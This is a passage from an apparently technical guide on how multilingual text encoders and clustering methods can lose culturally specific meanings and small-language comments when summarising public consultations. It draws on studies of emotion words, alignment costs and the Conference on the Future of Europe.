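Comments in different languages can mix well on a map, with supporters and opponents still apart, even though the encoder has lost an idea that only some residents have a word for. If the training pairs mostly translated *xiao*, the duty of children towards their parents, as "respect for parents", the encoder learned to put the two together. Contrastive training penalizes any distance between a sentence and its translation, even when the distance reflects a real difference, such as that between a duty and an attitude. *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?* (2025) describes such training as a corrective that moves encoders away from language-specific features, and a local concept can be one of those features. Training an encoder to copy an English encoder allows even less difference, because the target for the Mandarin sentence is the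 exact position of its English translation.

Some of the difference in meaning may survive, since encoders usually learn from ordinary text in each language first and later training rarely closes every gap. But translation matching can't show whether it has. Suppose encoder P gives a sentence about *xiao* and its English translation a similarity of 1.00, while encoder Q gives them 0.90 because it keeps an idea of duty that the English lacks. If the closest wrong translation scores 0.60 with both, both encoders pick the right one and get the same mark, even though P has lost the idea of duty. If the wrong translations score higher, P is less likely than Q to pick one, so losing the idea can improve its mark.

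Researchers sometimes treat tight clusters of translated sentences as evidence that the translations preserve meaning. *Evaluating Multilingual and Code-Switched Alignment in LLMs via Synthetic Natural Language Inference* (2025) does this with a plot of five English sentences and their translations. An encoder that had learned to ignore small differences between translations would produce the same clusters.

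A low similarity score doesn't prove that a local meaning has survived. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) scored English and Chinese texts that differed in local details such as slang and website names. With the same widely used encoder, one acceptable translation scored 0.452 and another 0.766. The low score came from unfamiliar wording, so a team can't set a threshold below which two texts are treated as expressing different concepts.

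### Words that dictionaries pair

Soriano and Ogarkova (2025), in *The meaning of ‘frustration’ across languages*, combined two psycholinguistic and two linguistic studies and found that English *frustration* refers to a typical, high-power anger, while the similar-looking Spanish (*frustración*), French (*frustration*) and German words refer to a low-power anger or to a feeling that isn't anger. High-power anger tends to lead to confrontation and low-power anger to withdrawal. A city that reads "Estoy frustrado con los autobuses" as "I'm frustrated with the buses" may therefore expect a protest from someone who has given up on the bus.

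English speakers rate *impressed* as clearly positive, while Italian speakers rate *impressionato* more negatively. This difference could cause a summary to count a comment on the wrong side of an issue. *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) uses the pair to introduce a comparison of 1,010 meanings in 41 languages. The study used embeddings trained separately on each language's Wikipedia, so the training did not push translations toward similar vectors.

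For each word, they found the 100 nearest words in its own language, translated those neighbours, and checked whether the translations were similarly close to the word's translation. English *beautiful* and French *beau* show how a pair can fail:

| Neighbour of *beautiful* | Similarity in English | French translation | Similarity to *beau* |
|---|---|---|---|
| colourful | 0.55 | multicolore | 0.22 |
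| love | 0.53 | aimer | 0.32 |
| delicate | 0.51 | fin | 0.20 |

The score is the correlation between the two columns of similarities, averaged with the correlation obtained by starting from the French side. With these three neighbours alone, it would be about 0.16. Across all the languages, the best-matched words were mostly for numbers, time and close relatives, with scores from 0.49 to 0.84. *Food* scored 0.42, *sad* 0.32 and *move* 0.14.

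Word embeddings also depend on the texts they are trained on, so these scores have to be compared with a baseline. When Thompson and colleagues compared English with English, using two different collections of text, the average score was only 0.53. Their scores also correlated fairly modestly (0.33) with people's ratings of Dutch and English word pairs. A low score for one word therefore doesn't establish that its meaning differs, though it is a reason to ask native speakers about the word.

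A more reliable finding is that word meanings matched better between languages whose speakers had similar cultures, even after the researchers allowed for geography and shared history. For emotion words, though, the link with culture was weak and not statistically significant. Lewis et al. (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, found that abstract meanings vary more than concrete ones across 35 languages, whereas Thompson and colleagues found no such difference. If Lewis et al. are right, summaries of consultations are especially at risk of losing culturally specific meanings, because residents argue more about fairness and rights than about concrete objects.

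### Emotion words in multilingual models

Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*, tested whether multilingual training makes other languages' emotion words behave like English ones. They put 271 English emotion words into phrases such as "I feel joy" and machine-translated the phrases into Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. For each emotion, they correlated its distances to the other emotions in one language with those in another. A correlation of 1 for joy would mean that both languages arrange the other emotions around it in the same pattern.

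The table gives the average correlation with English. In the first column, each language has its own model, and in the second, all the languages share XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model from 2019.

| Language | Separate models | Shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.222 | 0.628 |
| Chinese | 0.213 | 0.437 |
| Japanese | 0.055 | 0.485 |

The paper uses "Anglocentric" to mean that other languages' emotions take on a more English arrangement in the shared model. The arrangement of English emotions changed much less, with a correlation of 0.758 between the shared model and the English model. The corresponding correlations for the other languages were between 0.318 and 0.378. Havaldar and colleagues then tested a version of the shared model trained to copy an English encoder. This training changed the arrangement of Chinese emotions most. The correlation between the arrangements before and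 after training was 0.102 for Chinese and 0.483 for English.

The experiment is stronger evidence of convergence towards English than of a loss of culture. The separate models learned from different kinds of text, which alone would make their arrangements of emotions differ. When the researchers measured distance by cosine, the separate-model figures for Spanish and Chinese fell to about −0.22, so they are weak evidence of how Spanish or Chinese speakers relate emotions. The list of emotions was also originally in English. Its 271 entries became only 210 distinct phrases in Chinese, and it could not include emotions that have a name in Chinese but not in English.

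A direct check on a known cultural difference was inconclusive. Psychologists have found that Americans express pride more openly than Japanese people, and that shame is more acceptable in Japan. As expected, the embeddings placed English pride slightly closer to the positive end than Japanese pride, and English shame slightly closer to the negative end than Japanese shame. The researchers had also predicted that English pride would be the more intense feeling, but the embeddings did not show this.

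Newer models appear to preserve more. Ries, Deas and McKeown (2026), in *Examining Multilingual Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure*, avoided the English list by taking the 200 most common feelings that people named in their own stories in each of four languages. They then examined the internal states of three recent language models. These were the five feelings closest to *frustrated*, *frustré* and *frustrado* in Qwen3-8B, with the French and Spanish words in English:

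| English | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| annoyed | offended | discouraged |
| irritated | irritated | desperate |
| upset | disappointed | distressed |
| angry | helpless | annoyed |
| furious | furious | disappointed |

The English and Spanish columns fit Soriano and Ogarkova's findings well. The French evidence is mixed, since *furieux* (furious) was among the five nearest words in all three models. The models still leaned towards English in one respect. Ries and colleagues trained simple predictors that used the model's internal state to estimate how positive a feeling is. For Spanish and French, the predictors recovered the ratings of the English translation more easily than those of the original word. This did not hold for Mandarin, and the French ratings did not come from native speakers, so Spanish provides the clearest case.

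These models learned to generate text, not to place translations together, so the result doesn't show that a current sentence encoder would keep *frustrated* and *frustrado* apart. Another part of the study shows how the difference could disappear. Before Ries and colleagues removed the effect of language, 13–27% of translation pairs fell in the same group of feelings. Afterwards, 61–81% did, compared with 16–21% expected by chance. Removing the effect of language therefore reduced splitting by language. But *frustrated* and *frustrado* would presumably count as a translation pair, so grouping them together would be scored as a success even if their meanings differ.

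Checking whether comments sound positive or negative probably wouldn't catch the loss of culturally specific meanings. Sikora, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026), in *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis*, compared the directions in aligned word embeddings that best predict people's ratings of words. The English and Polish directions for positive versus negative had a cosine similarity of about 0.88, compared with 0.64 to 0.72 for dominance, the feeling of being in control. Sikora and colleagues warn that some of the difference comes from the texts and word lists behind the embeddings. Still, the weaker match was for the sense of control, which is close to what separates English *frustration* from its Spanish counterpart.

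### What alignment can cost

*Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (2025) describes a conflict between representing the same concept identically in every language and adapting to what people in each culture mean. Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, measured this conflict by giving multiple-choice questions to Google's language model Gemma 3 12B. They studied a generative model's answers, not embeddings of comments or clusters, so their percentages don't directly measure how often a consultation would merge two views.

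The researchers scored each method on two measures. Knowledge transfer is the change in accuracy on questions whose answer is the same everywhere, such as how much of the body is water. Cultural localisation is the change in accuracy on questions whose answer depends on the place, such as the emergency number. They removed the country's name from the localisation questions, so the model had to infer the country from the language. A method that improves transfer but lowers localisation causes what they call cultural erasure.

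They compared four ways of bringing languages together:

- **Multilingual instruction tuning** trains the model on the same questions and answers in seven languages.
- **Middle-layer alignment** adds a contrastive loss at layer 24 of the model's 48. It has the same form as the loss for training encoders, with the scaling number s set to 1.
- **Cross-lingual optimisation** trains the model to prefer an answer in the language of the question over the same answer in another language.
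- **English steering** leaves the model's training alone. It averages the difference v between the internal states for English questions and for their translations, then changes each state h to h + 2v at layer 20.

The table gives average accuracy in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic.

| Method | Universal questions | Cultural questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9% | 47.6% |
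| English steering | 59.1% | 47.0% |
| Multilingual instruction tuning | 59.7% | 46.9% |
| Cross-lingual optimisation | 60.8% | 44.3% |
| Middle-layer alignment | 61.2% | 45.0% |

All four methods did better on universal questions and worse on cultural ones, and the two with the largest gains also had the largest losses. These results are averages across languages, which differed widely. Cross-lingual optimisation lowered accuracy on cultural questions from 38.9% to 31.7% in Arabic but only from 58.6% to 57.9% in Chinese, so an organiser who tested only Chinese would have seen little loss.

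Han and colleagues then tried to recover the local answers. They compared the model's internal states for the same questions with and without a country's name, and used the average difference as a second steering vector. In the instruction-tuned model, adding this vector at layer 20 raised accuracy on cultural questions from 46.9% to 48.1%, while adding it at layer 28 raised accuracy to 54.5%, with no loss on universal questions. At layer 28 the vector was also nearly at right angles to the English one, so the two interfered less. Their final method, "surgical steering", adds the English vector at layer 20 and the local one at layer 28.

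| Model | Cultural questions, before | Cultural questions, with both vectors |
|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 47.6% | 55.4% |
| Multilingual instruction tuning | 46.9% | 54.4% |
| Cross-lingual optimisation | 44.3% | 50.9% |

Han and colleagues conclude that alignment suppresses cultural knowledge without entirely erasing it, and that steering recovers part of it. The figures support this, but steering improved the unaligned model by 7.8 points, more than it improved the model with cross-lingual optimisation. Much of the gain is therefore knowledge that the model wasn't using even before alignment. The gap between the two models grew from 3.4 points to 4.5, so steering did not make up for the loss caused by alignment.

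The main lesson for a consultation is that the kind of training encoders receive can improve the usual multilingual scores while making local knowledge harder to use. The remedy is harder to apply here, because most teams receive only a finished embedding and can't change layer 28. Adding one "local" vector to every Portuguese comment would also move them all in the same direction, which could make comments group by language again without separating any two ideas within Portuguese.

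### The minimal-pair test

Encoder developers seldom report whether their models preserve culturally specific meanings, which a consultation team needs to know. *Granite Embedding Multilingual R2 Models* (2026), for instance, presents two recent encoders mainly by their scores on text and code search. The team can write its own test using minimal pairs, which are pairs of statements that differ only in the local meaning being tested. The pipeline passes if it separates the statements in these pairs better than it separates paraphrases.

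First the team has to find distinctions to test. In *Naming Feeling*, Ogarkova, Soriano and Lehr described emotional situations to speakers of English, German, French, Spanish and Russian and asked what they would call the feeling. A city could do the same with a cancelled bus or a relative who needs care. If one group regularly uses two words where another uses one, that distinction is worth testing. Asking people directly which of their words are hard to translate tends to produce famous examples that no resident would write.

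Native speakers then write three statements in their own language for each distinction. This invented set uses the French idea that a *service public* implies equal access for everyone:

| Role | Statement |
|---|---|
| Original | "Le bus doit rester un service public" |
| Paraphrase | "Il faut que le bus reste un service public" |
| Contrast | "Le bus doit rester un service de la ville" (a service run by the city) |

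A hurried translator could turn all three statements into "The bus must remain a public service". The paraphrase should change about as many words as the contrast does. Otherwise an encoder that responds mainly to wording could pass or fail for reasons unrelated to the concept, as Blair and colleagues' reversed opinions showed. Other native speakers should read the statements without being told which is which, and the team should drop any set in which these readers miss the difference or think the paraphrase changes the meaning.

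For each set, the analyst calculates

margin = cos(original, paraphrase) − cos(original, contrast)

If the paraphrase scores 0.93 and the contrast 0.95, the margin is −0.02 and the encoder has failed that set. With 40 sets, guessing would give about 20 positive margins, and 26 or more only about 4% of the time. The team should also write 40 sets around a distinction that English shares, such as "free for everyone" and "free for residents". Suppose these are the results:

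| Positive margins | Local distinctions | Shared distinctions |
|---|---|---|
| French originals | 25 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Translated into English | 17 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

The encoder can detect small changes of meaning in French, but it is worse at detecting culturally specific ones, and translation widens this gap. If the scores in both columns had been low, the encoder would be insensitive to fine distinctions in general, and there would be no reason to attribute the loss to culture.

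A positive margin may still be too small to affect the clusters, so the team should add the statements to a copy of the real comments and run the whole pipeline. If the pipeline puts 14 of the 40 contrasts in a different cluster from their originals, but also does this to 12 of the 40 paraphrases, most of the 14 separations are probably due to instability. The same comparison will show whether a repair that removes language information has also removed the local distinction.

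When the pipeline fails, the simplest remedy is to stop relying on distance for that distinction. A bilingual reader can label the comments that use *service public* in the French sense, or a language model can label them using a written definition, with a reader checking its work. The team can then count those comments separately. A shared label such as "culturally specific" would not be enough. *Wisdom in Unity* (2026), a paper on figurative language in proverbs, found that a proverb and its translation can both have that label without meaning the same thing.

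### Speakers of one language differ

An obvious objection to all this is that people who share a language may not share a culture or an opinion. A Portuguese speaker in a European city may come from Lisbon, São Paulo or Praia, or may have been born locally, and two sisters from Lisbon may disagree about what a public service is. Havaldar and colleagues acknowledge that they equate language with culture. Han and colleagues' benchmark also does this, treating Spain's answers as correct for Spanish and Algeria's as correct for Arabic, so it would mark a model wrong for giving the Mexican answer to a question in Spanish.

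Evidence from language models supports the objection. In *CULEMO*, Belay, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked native speakers in six countries how they would feel in 400 situations. The majority answers in Germany and India matched for only 29% of the situations, and even the countries that agreed most matched for only 55%. Most respondents in the United States and Mexico chose guilt for not tipping a waiter, while most in Germany chose no particular emotion. Adding "You live in India" to a Hindi prompt improved GPT-4's accuracy in predicting the majority answers by 21 percentage points, so the Hindi wording alone had not given the model enough information about whose reactions to predict. Naming Mexico in a Spanish prompt improved accuracy by one point. The majority answers also hide disagreement within each country, since as few as three of five people could decide them.

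Models can also infer too much from a language. Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, asked five models for advice on matters such as health and business, with no cultural cues in the questions. Even after the answers were translated into English, another language model could match most of them to the culture associated with the original language. A model that labels comments might likewise read a Brazilian assumption into a Portuguese comment whose writer has never been to Brazil.

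The minimal-pair test avoids much of this problem because it compares statements within one language and makes no claim about who holds which view. If a third of French speakers mean equal access by *service public* and the rest mean only that the city runs the buses, the pipeline can tell the two groups apart only if it preserves that distinction. The writers and checkers should come from different communities that speak the language, and the team should record their disagreements instead of averaging their judgments. A distinction that Brazilians notice and Portuguese people don't is still worth keeping if Brazilians are taking part.

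However, the team shouldn't decide what a comment means from the language it's written in. Suppose 100 Mandarin comments on care for the elderly mention *xiao*, or filial duty. Sixty say that families should provide the care without the city, and 40 say that the city should help children fulfil their duty. Filing all 100 under "opposes city support" would recognise the concept but misreport the views of 40 people. If a comment doesn't make its position clear, the organisers can ask its writer.

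## Forming clusters when languages have unequal numbers of speakers

Even if an encoder passes every test described so far, the summary can omit what speakers of a small language said. A clustering algorithm groups comments into a cluster only if enough of them express a similar view. Most consultations receive far more comments in some languages than in others, and clustering settings that suit the language with the most comments can leave smaller languages with few clusters or none.

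### How k-means divides comments

K-means, which Polis applies to voting records, can also sort comments by their embeddings. The organiser chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm looks for the k centres that minimise

total = Σ ‖x − c(x)‖²

where x is a comment's embedding and c(x) is the centre nearest to it. Every comment counts equally in this sum, so a centre usually reduces the total most where there are thousands of comments.

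Imagine 4,500 English comments about late buses at the point (−1, 0), 4,500 English comments about fares at (1, 0), and 300 Portuguese comments asking for a bus to the industrial estate at (0, 3). With k = 2, the algorithm could give the Portuguese comments a centre of their own and leave all the English comments around (0, 0), for a total of 9,000 × 1² = 9,000. Or it could separate lateness from fares and add the Portuguese comments to one of them. Merging groups of n₁ and n₂ comments at a distance d adds

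n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂) × d² = (4,500 × 300 / 4,800) × 10 ≈ 2,813

which is much less than 9,000. K-means would therefore file the Portuguese request under lateness or fares, although it is further from both (3.2) than they are from each other (2). With 300 comments in each group, the totals would be 600 and 1,500, and the Portuguese request would have its own cluster.

Setting k to 3 solves this example. But in a real consultation the English comments cover dozens of subjects, and using an extra centre to split them further nearly always reduces the total more than giving that centre to a small language would. K-means also places every comment in some cluster, so the output doesn't show that the 300 comments fit badly.

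### What UMAP and HDBSCAN do

HDBSCAN determines the number of clusters from the data and can leave comments unclustered. It usually works on a map made by UMAP, which links each comment to its nearest neighbours, often 15 of them. Each link has the weight exp(−(d − ρ) / σ), where d is the distance to the neighbour, ρ is the distance to the closest neighbour, and σ is a scale that UMAP sets separately for each comment. UMAP then arranges the comments so that strongly linked ones are close together.

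The separate scales can help a small language because they make a sparse region look about as dense as a crowded one. But in a group of only 12 comments, each comment has just 11 others to link to, so at least 4 of its 15 links go to comments on other subjects and pull the group towards them. Using fewer neighbours protects small groups but tends to break large ones into fragments.

HDBSCAN then works as follows:

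1. For each comment, measure the distance to its m-th nearest neighbour. This is its core distance, which is large for isolated comments.
2. Treat the distance between two comments as the largest of three numbers: their actual distance and their two core distances.
3. Connect all the comments by the shortest possible links, then remove the links one by one, starting with the longest, so that the network falls apart.
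4. Whenever a piece breaks in two, count the parts as new clusters only if both reach the minimum cluster size. A part below the minimum drops out.
5. Keep the clusters that survive over the widest range of distances, and label everything else "noise".

HDBSCAN labels a comment as noise only because too few similar comments are nearby, so the comment may still be clear and important. In the widely used Python version, m defaults to the minimum cluster size. If both are 30, the thirtieth neighbour of any comment in a group of 28 lies outside the group, which makes the group look sparse even before step 4 removes it.

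### A minimum of 30 comments

Now suppose the city receives 9,000 comments in English, 700 in French and 300 in Portuguese, and the minimum cluster size is 30. To isolate the effect of this setting, assume that the algorithm finds every group that reaches the minimum. In each language, 4% of the comments say that night buses feel unsafe. Another 8% of the Portuguese comments ask for ticket machines with a Portuguese menu, a request that appears in no English or French comments.

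| Concern | English | French | Portuguese | Result with language splitting | Result with good alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe night buses | 360 | 28 | 12 | One cluster of 360 | One cluster of 400 |
| Ticket machines | 0 | 0 | 24 | No cluster | No cluster |

When the encoder separates comments by language, the count misses 40 people, and the summary presents safety at night as a concern only of English speakers. A better encoder fixes this, but it doesn't help the 24 people who want a Portuguese menu. Their comments are already as close together as they should be, and it is the threshold that excludes them.

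The same minimum cluster size is a different share of each language's comments. A concern that only one language group holds needs 0.3% of the English comments to form a cluster, 4.3% of the French or 10% of the Portuguese. Thirty English speakers who complain about a single bus stop would therefore get a cluster. Lowering the minimum to 20 would let the comments about ticket machines form a cluster, but the 12 Portuguese comments about night buses would still need good alignment with comments in other languages. It would also raise the maximum number of English clusters from 300 to 450.

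In practice, clustering software misses some comments even in groups large enough to form a cluster. In *Semantic Analysis Experiments for French Citizens' Contribution*, Guembour, Dominguès and Ploux (2025) analysed notebooks in which people wrote their views during the Grand Débat National, France's 2019 national consultation. They linked sentences with a cosine similarity of at least 0.68, then used an algorithm that finds densely connected parts of a network. The combination they judged best placed 23,375 of 50,000 sentences in clusters. Another encoder with the same threshold placed 17,721.

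All these sentences were in French, so splitting by language can't explain the omissions. A fixed threshold could do more harm in a multilingual consultation. In the earlier example with language offsets, a comment and its translation scored 0.5, while two different opinions in English scored 0.8. With a threshold of 0.68, the team would have linked the two different opinions but not the comment and its translation.

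Guembour and colleagues also worked on a random sample because their computers couldn't process all 2.8 million sentences. A city that sampled one comment in ten would keep about two of the 24 on ticket machines. If it has to sample, it should sample only the English comments and keep all the others.

### Two scores for judging clusters

Teams often choose their settings by the silhouette score. For one comment it is

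silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other comments in its cluster and b is the average distance to the comments in the nearest other cluster. If a is 0.3 and b is 0.5, the score is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. The average over all comments can range from −1 to 1. Near 0, comments are about as close to a neighbouring cluster as to their own.

The silhouette score is calculated without human judgement, so splitting comments by language can improve it. For example, suppose the earlier encoder with offsets of length 1 is given equal numbers of English and Portuguese comments, and half of each ask for free buses and half for lower fares. Sorting the comments into two clusters by opinion gives a silhouette of 0.45, while sorting them by language gives 0.71. A team that picked the higher score would therefore group the comments by language instead of opinion.

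The adjusted Rand index compares the clusters with groups that human readers have made. It looks at pairs of comments:

index = (T − E) / (M − E)

The adjusted Rand index measures how closely two groupings agree. It equals (T − E) / (M − E), where T is the number of pairs that are together in both groupings, E is the number expected by chance, and M is the average number of pairs together in each grouping. Identical groupings score 1, and random ones score about 0. For example, readers might put three English complaints and one Portuguese complaint about late buses in one group, and two comments about parking in another, while the software puts the Portuguese complaint with the parking comments. The readers' groups contain 7 pairs and the software's contain 6, and 4 pairs appear in both, so T is 4. With 15 possible pairs, E is 7 × 6 / 15 = 2.8. M is 6.5, so the index is (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 −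 2.8), or about 0.32.

Calculating the index requires labelled comments, and the languages with the most comments dominate the result. Of all the pairs among the city's 10,000 comments, 81% consist of two English comments and only 0.09% of two Portuguese ones. An analyst should therefore calculate the index separately for each language and for pairs of comments in different languages.

### The Conference on the Future of Europe

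The European Union's three main institutions ran the Conference on the Future of Europe in 2021 and 2022. On its online platform, people could propose, endorse and comment on ideas in any of the EU's 24 official languages, and software translated every text. By 20 February 2022, according to Kantar Public's *Multilingual Digital Platform of the Conference on the Future of Europe* (2022), the platform had 43,734 contributions: 16,274 ideas, 21,264 comments and 6,196 events. Participation was very uneven across countries.

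| Country | Contributions | Per million inhabitants |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 6,681 | 81 |
| Hungary | 2,374 | 243 |
| Poland | 778 | 21 |
| Luxembourg | 171 | 281 |
| Cyprus | 104 | 88 |

These figures are a poor guide to which languages people used. In *CoFE*, Barriere, Jacquet and Hemamou (2022) compiled 4,200 of the proposals and 20,000 comments into a dataset and found 26 languages, including Catalan and Esperanto. They call the distribution "very unbalanced", with English, German, French, Spanish and Italian the most common. Ireland and Malta, the two member states where English is an official language, account for only 396 of Kantar Public's contributions. Many of the English texts therefore probably came from people with another first language, although 26.9% of contributions had no country listed. An analysis of Polish-language comments would miss Polish speakers who wrote in English.

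The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), built software to group the contributions across languages. Knowledge4Policy's *Making Sense across languages of citizens' Contributions to the Conference* (2022) describes it as a tool for analysts, who could search the texts and explore links between them. Stefanovitch and Jacquet (2021), in *Text mining as a support for public consultation*, presented an early evaluation with an encoder for about 100 languages, more than 8,000 sentences and more than 100 clusters. They reported three silhouette scores:

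- 0.14 for "summary" clusters
- −0.001 for "whole" clusters
- −0.023 for "topic" clusters

The presentation doesn't define the three types, but their names may refer to summaries of contributions, their full text and the platform's topics. Sentences in the "whole" and "topic" clusters were on average no closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. The "summary" clusters were only slightly better separated. The scores don't show whether language caused the overlap.

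*Graph and Embedding based Approach for Text Clustering* (Stefanovitch, Jacquet and De Longueville, 2023) later described a method for detecting topics in a large multilingual consultation. Neither the 2021 presentation nor Kantar Public's description of its methods gives a quality score for any single language, so they provide no evidence that the clusters were as good in Maltese or Estonian as in English.

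Weak clusters affected the report less than they would have in an automatic pipeline, because Kantar Public's researchers read the ideas and grouped them by hand, with the software's help. They kept issues that few people had raised if these offered a new perspective, so a concern with 24 comments could get into the report. However, they ranked themes by how often they occurred, and they used the software to find repeated ideas in other languages. If it missed the Finnish versions of an idea, that idea could rank lower.

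The JRC's own review, *Harnessing innovation on online deliberation* (2025), suggests that repeated ideas remained a problem. It lists identifying unique ideas among the platform's challenges, along with even participation across countries. Rosa, one of its two authors, writes in *Report on harnessing innovation on online deliberation* that more than 53,000 people contributed ideas and comments, but that some member states and demographic groups were underrepresented.

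Languages were also unequal in the Conference's face-to-face panels, even with professional interpreters. *Using the Conference on the Future of Europe to Consider a Multilingual* (2025) draws on observation of one panel of about 200 randomly selected citizens, who worked in groups of 15 with at most five languages per group. Interpreters often translated a smaller language into English, French or German first and then into the others, which slowed the exchange. The groups' written proposals also went through Google Translate. In one case, a French speaker's *égalité* (equality) reached a Romanian moderator through an interpreter, and it came back to the French speakers in the spreadsheet as *émancipation*.

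When technical problems cut off the interpretation, a 77-year-old Hungarian man was left isolated in his group. Swedish participants' references to the welfare state led to several misunderstandings with Romanians. During breaks, people mostly talked to others who shared their language. Interpretation also helped by reducing the advantage of forceful speakers, because the interpreters kept an even tone and the pace was slower. These are one observer's notes, which show that such things happened but not how often. They are still a reason not to treat the panels' conclusions as a neutral standard for checking the platform's clusters.

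### Errors by language in Claim2Vec

The best recent measurements of multilingual clustering come from fact-checking. In *Claim2Vec*, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2026) trained the encoder bge-m3 on 28,000 pairs of similar claims, many of them in different languages. Two claims belong together if the same fact-check answers both, as with versions of the false claim that Covid vaccines contain graphene. The largest test collection has 42,400 claims in 64 languages. Its nearly 16,000 correct clusters are based on the judgements of three language models.

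The choice of algorithm mattered a great deal. These are adjusted Rand indices with the tuned encoder:

| Algorithm | ClaimCheck (1,187 claims) | ClaimMatch (1,171 claims) | MultiClaim-Test (42,400 claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agglomerative | 0.906 | 0.762 | 0.625 |
| HDBSCAN, after UMAP | 0.847 | 0.685 | 0.007 |
| Leiden community detection | 0.815 | 0.692 | 0.371 |

Agglomerative clustering starts with every text in its own cluster and keeps merging the closest clusters until the remaining ones are too far apart. HDBSCAN did well on the two small collections but no better than chance on the large one. The researchers set the minimum cluster size to two, so a high minimum doesn't explain the result. HDBSCAN may have put a great many claims into one enormous cluster, or the calculation may have treated all the claims it labelled as noise as a single cluster. The correct clusters also contain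 fewer than three claims on average. A consultation has larger groups, so HDBSCAN might not fail there, but a team that has tested it on 1,000 comments should test it again on 40,000.

Compared with bge-m3, the tuned encoder reduced split errors, in which claims from one correct cluster end up in several, from 8,474 to 6,383. The opposite errors, which correspond to false merging, fell only from 3,495 to 3,258. Split errors fell by 25% here and by 35% and 43% on the smaller collections, although the paper's conclusion states that tuning corrected most of them. Correct clusters with several languages improved the most, which suggests that the training reduced splitting by language.

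The rate of remaining errors was consistently low for claims in English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. It was persistently higher for claims in Dutch, Bulgarian, Croatian, Czech, Danish, Finnish, Greek, Romanian and Slovak, all official languages of the European Union. Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga suggest that the encoder saw less text in these languages during training. If the same pattern held in a consultation, speakers of small languages would have fewer comments to reach the minimum cluster size, and the encoder would be more likely to scatter those comments.

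On ClaimCheck, several encoders had silhouettes of only 0.23 to 0.29 but adjusted Rand indices above 0.8, so the JRC's score of 0.14 doesn't prove that its clusters are useless. The encoder with the higher silhouette also isn't always the better one. On the largest collection, paraphrase-multilingual-mpnet-base-v2 had a higher silhouette than bge-m3 (0.246 against 0.229) but a lower adjusted Rand index (0.540 against 0.610).

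A city should test the tuned encoder on opinions before adopting it. The same fact-check can apply to both a claim and its denial, so training an encoder to match claims with fact-checks does little to teach it to separate supporters from opponents.

### Rewriting comments before clustering

Long comments cause another kind of loss. If a Portuguese speaker's comment is mainly about fares and mentions ticket machines in the last line, it will probably end up in the fares cluster. Lequeu, Labat and colleagues (2026) address this in *The GDN-CC Dataset* by dividing each contribution into separate points and having a language model rewrite each as a clear statement that makes sense on its own. They developed the method on 1,231 answers from the Grand Débat National, which annotators divided into 2,285 points, and then applied it to 240,000 answers, producing 301,000 points.

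Dividing comments into separate points can help a small language reach the minimum cluster size. If 24 Portuguese comments are mainly about ticket machines and another 10 mention them in passing, dividing them would give the city 34 points on the subject. Rewriting the comments should also make it easier to group badly written ones with well-written ones.

The researchers clustered the texts with UMAP and HDBSCAN. Rewriting raised the average silhouette score from 0.46 to 0.59. They also showed GPT-4.1-nano, a small language model, two pairs of texts and asked which pair was more coherent. The texts in each pair came from the same cluster, and each pair came from a different clustering.

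| Comparison | Preferred by the model | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Whole contributions or separate points | Separate points | 84% |
| Separate points or rewritten points | Rewritten points | 91% |
| Original wording of points, grouped before or after rewriting | Grouped after rewriting | 90% |

The last comparison is the most convincing, because the model was given only original wording and couldn't favour a result just for its better prose. Still, nobody checked these judgements against groups made by hand, and Lequeu and colleagues acknowledge that such results depend on the wording of the prompt. The test also can't detect language splitting. If the software put English complaints about late buses in one cluster and Portuguese ones in another, every pair within each cluster would still look coherent. The test also doesn't penalise an algorithm for leaving comments out.

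Rewriting can also change what people said. Lequeu and colleagues examined 100 rewrites that annotators had corrected and found that 72% of the errors were analysis or conclusions that the writer had never expressed. Such additions could improve the silhouette if the model gave many different comments the same stock justification. A smaller model trained on the annotators' versions added such material in 2% of cases, compared with 19% for GPT-4.1, though the smaller model misread or oversimplified the point in another 12%.

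All of this evidence is in French. To get the same quality in Portuguese, a city might need hundreds of corrected Portuguese rewrites, which is hard to justify for 300 comments. Rewriting everything in English would be worse, because it would combine the risks of translation with those of rewriting.

### Remedies for small languages

The table applies three remedies to the city's comments, on the assumption that the encoder still splits languages.

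| Remedy | Unsafe night buses (360, 28 and 12) | Ticket machines (24) | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give each language equal total weight | Three separate clusters | One cluster | A single comment can count as a group |
| Cluster each language separately, then match | One matched group of 400 | One Portuguese cluster | Wrong matches |
| Have people read the noise comments | A reader can add the 40 missing comments | A reader can report the concern | Time, and the reader's judgement |

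To give each language the same total weight, every French comment has to count about 13 times and every Portuguese comment 30 times. A single Portuguese comment then meets the minimum cluster size of 30. Using the square roots of these weights is less extreme, since each Portuguese comment counts about 5.5 times and six are needed to reach the minimum. K-means accepts weights easily, but standard HDBSCAN does not, and duplicating comments instead creates artificial clusters of identical texts.

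Weights also need a justification. Weighting each language equally gives 300 Portuguese speakers as much influence as 9,000 English speakers. Weighting by population would have made a contribution from Poland count 13 times as much as one from Luxembourg. But people chose whether to take part, and weighting can't make them representative. Population weighting would also magnify the effect of organised campaigns. A proposal for Esperanto as a common language drew 233 comments on the Conference's platform, far more than you would expect from the number of Esperanto speakers.

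A simpler version leaves the comments unweighted and changes the rule for keeping clusters. The team runs HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of 10, then keeps any cluster that has at least 30 comments or at least 5% of the comments in one language. This rule keeps the 24 comments on ticket machines but drops a group of 24 English comments.

Clustering each language separately lets the team use a minimum cluster size of 30 for English and 10 for French and Portuguese. Language offsets can't split a cluster whose comments are all in one language. They also do less harm in the matching step, because a Portuguese cluster is compared only with English candidates, which all have the same offset. Even a weakly aligned encoder can therefore rank the right match first.

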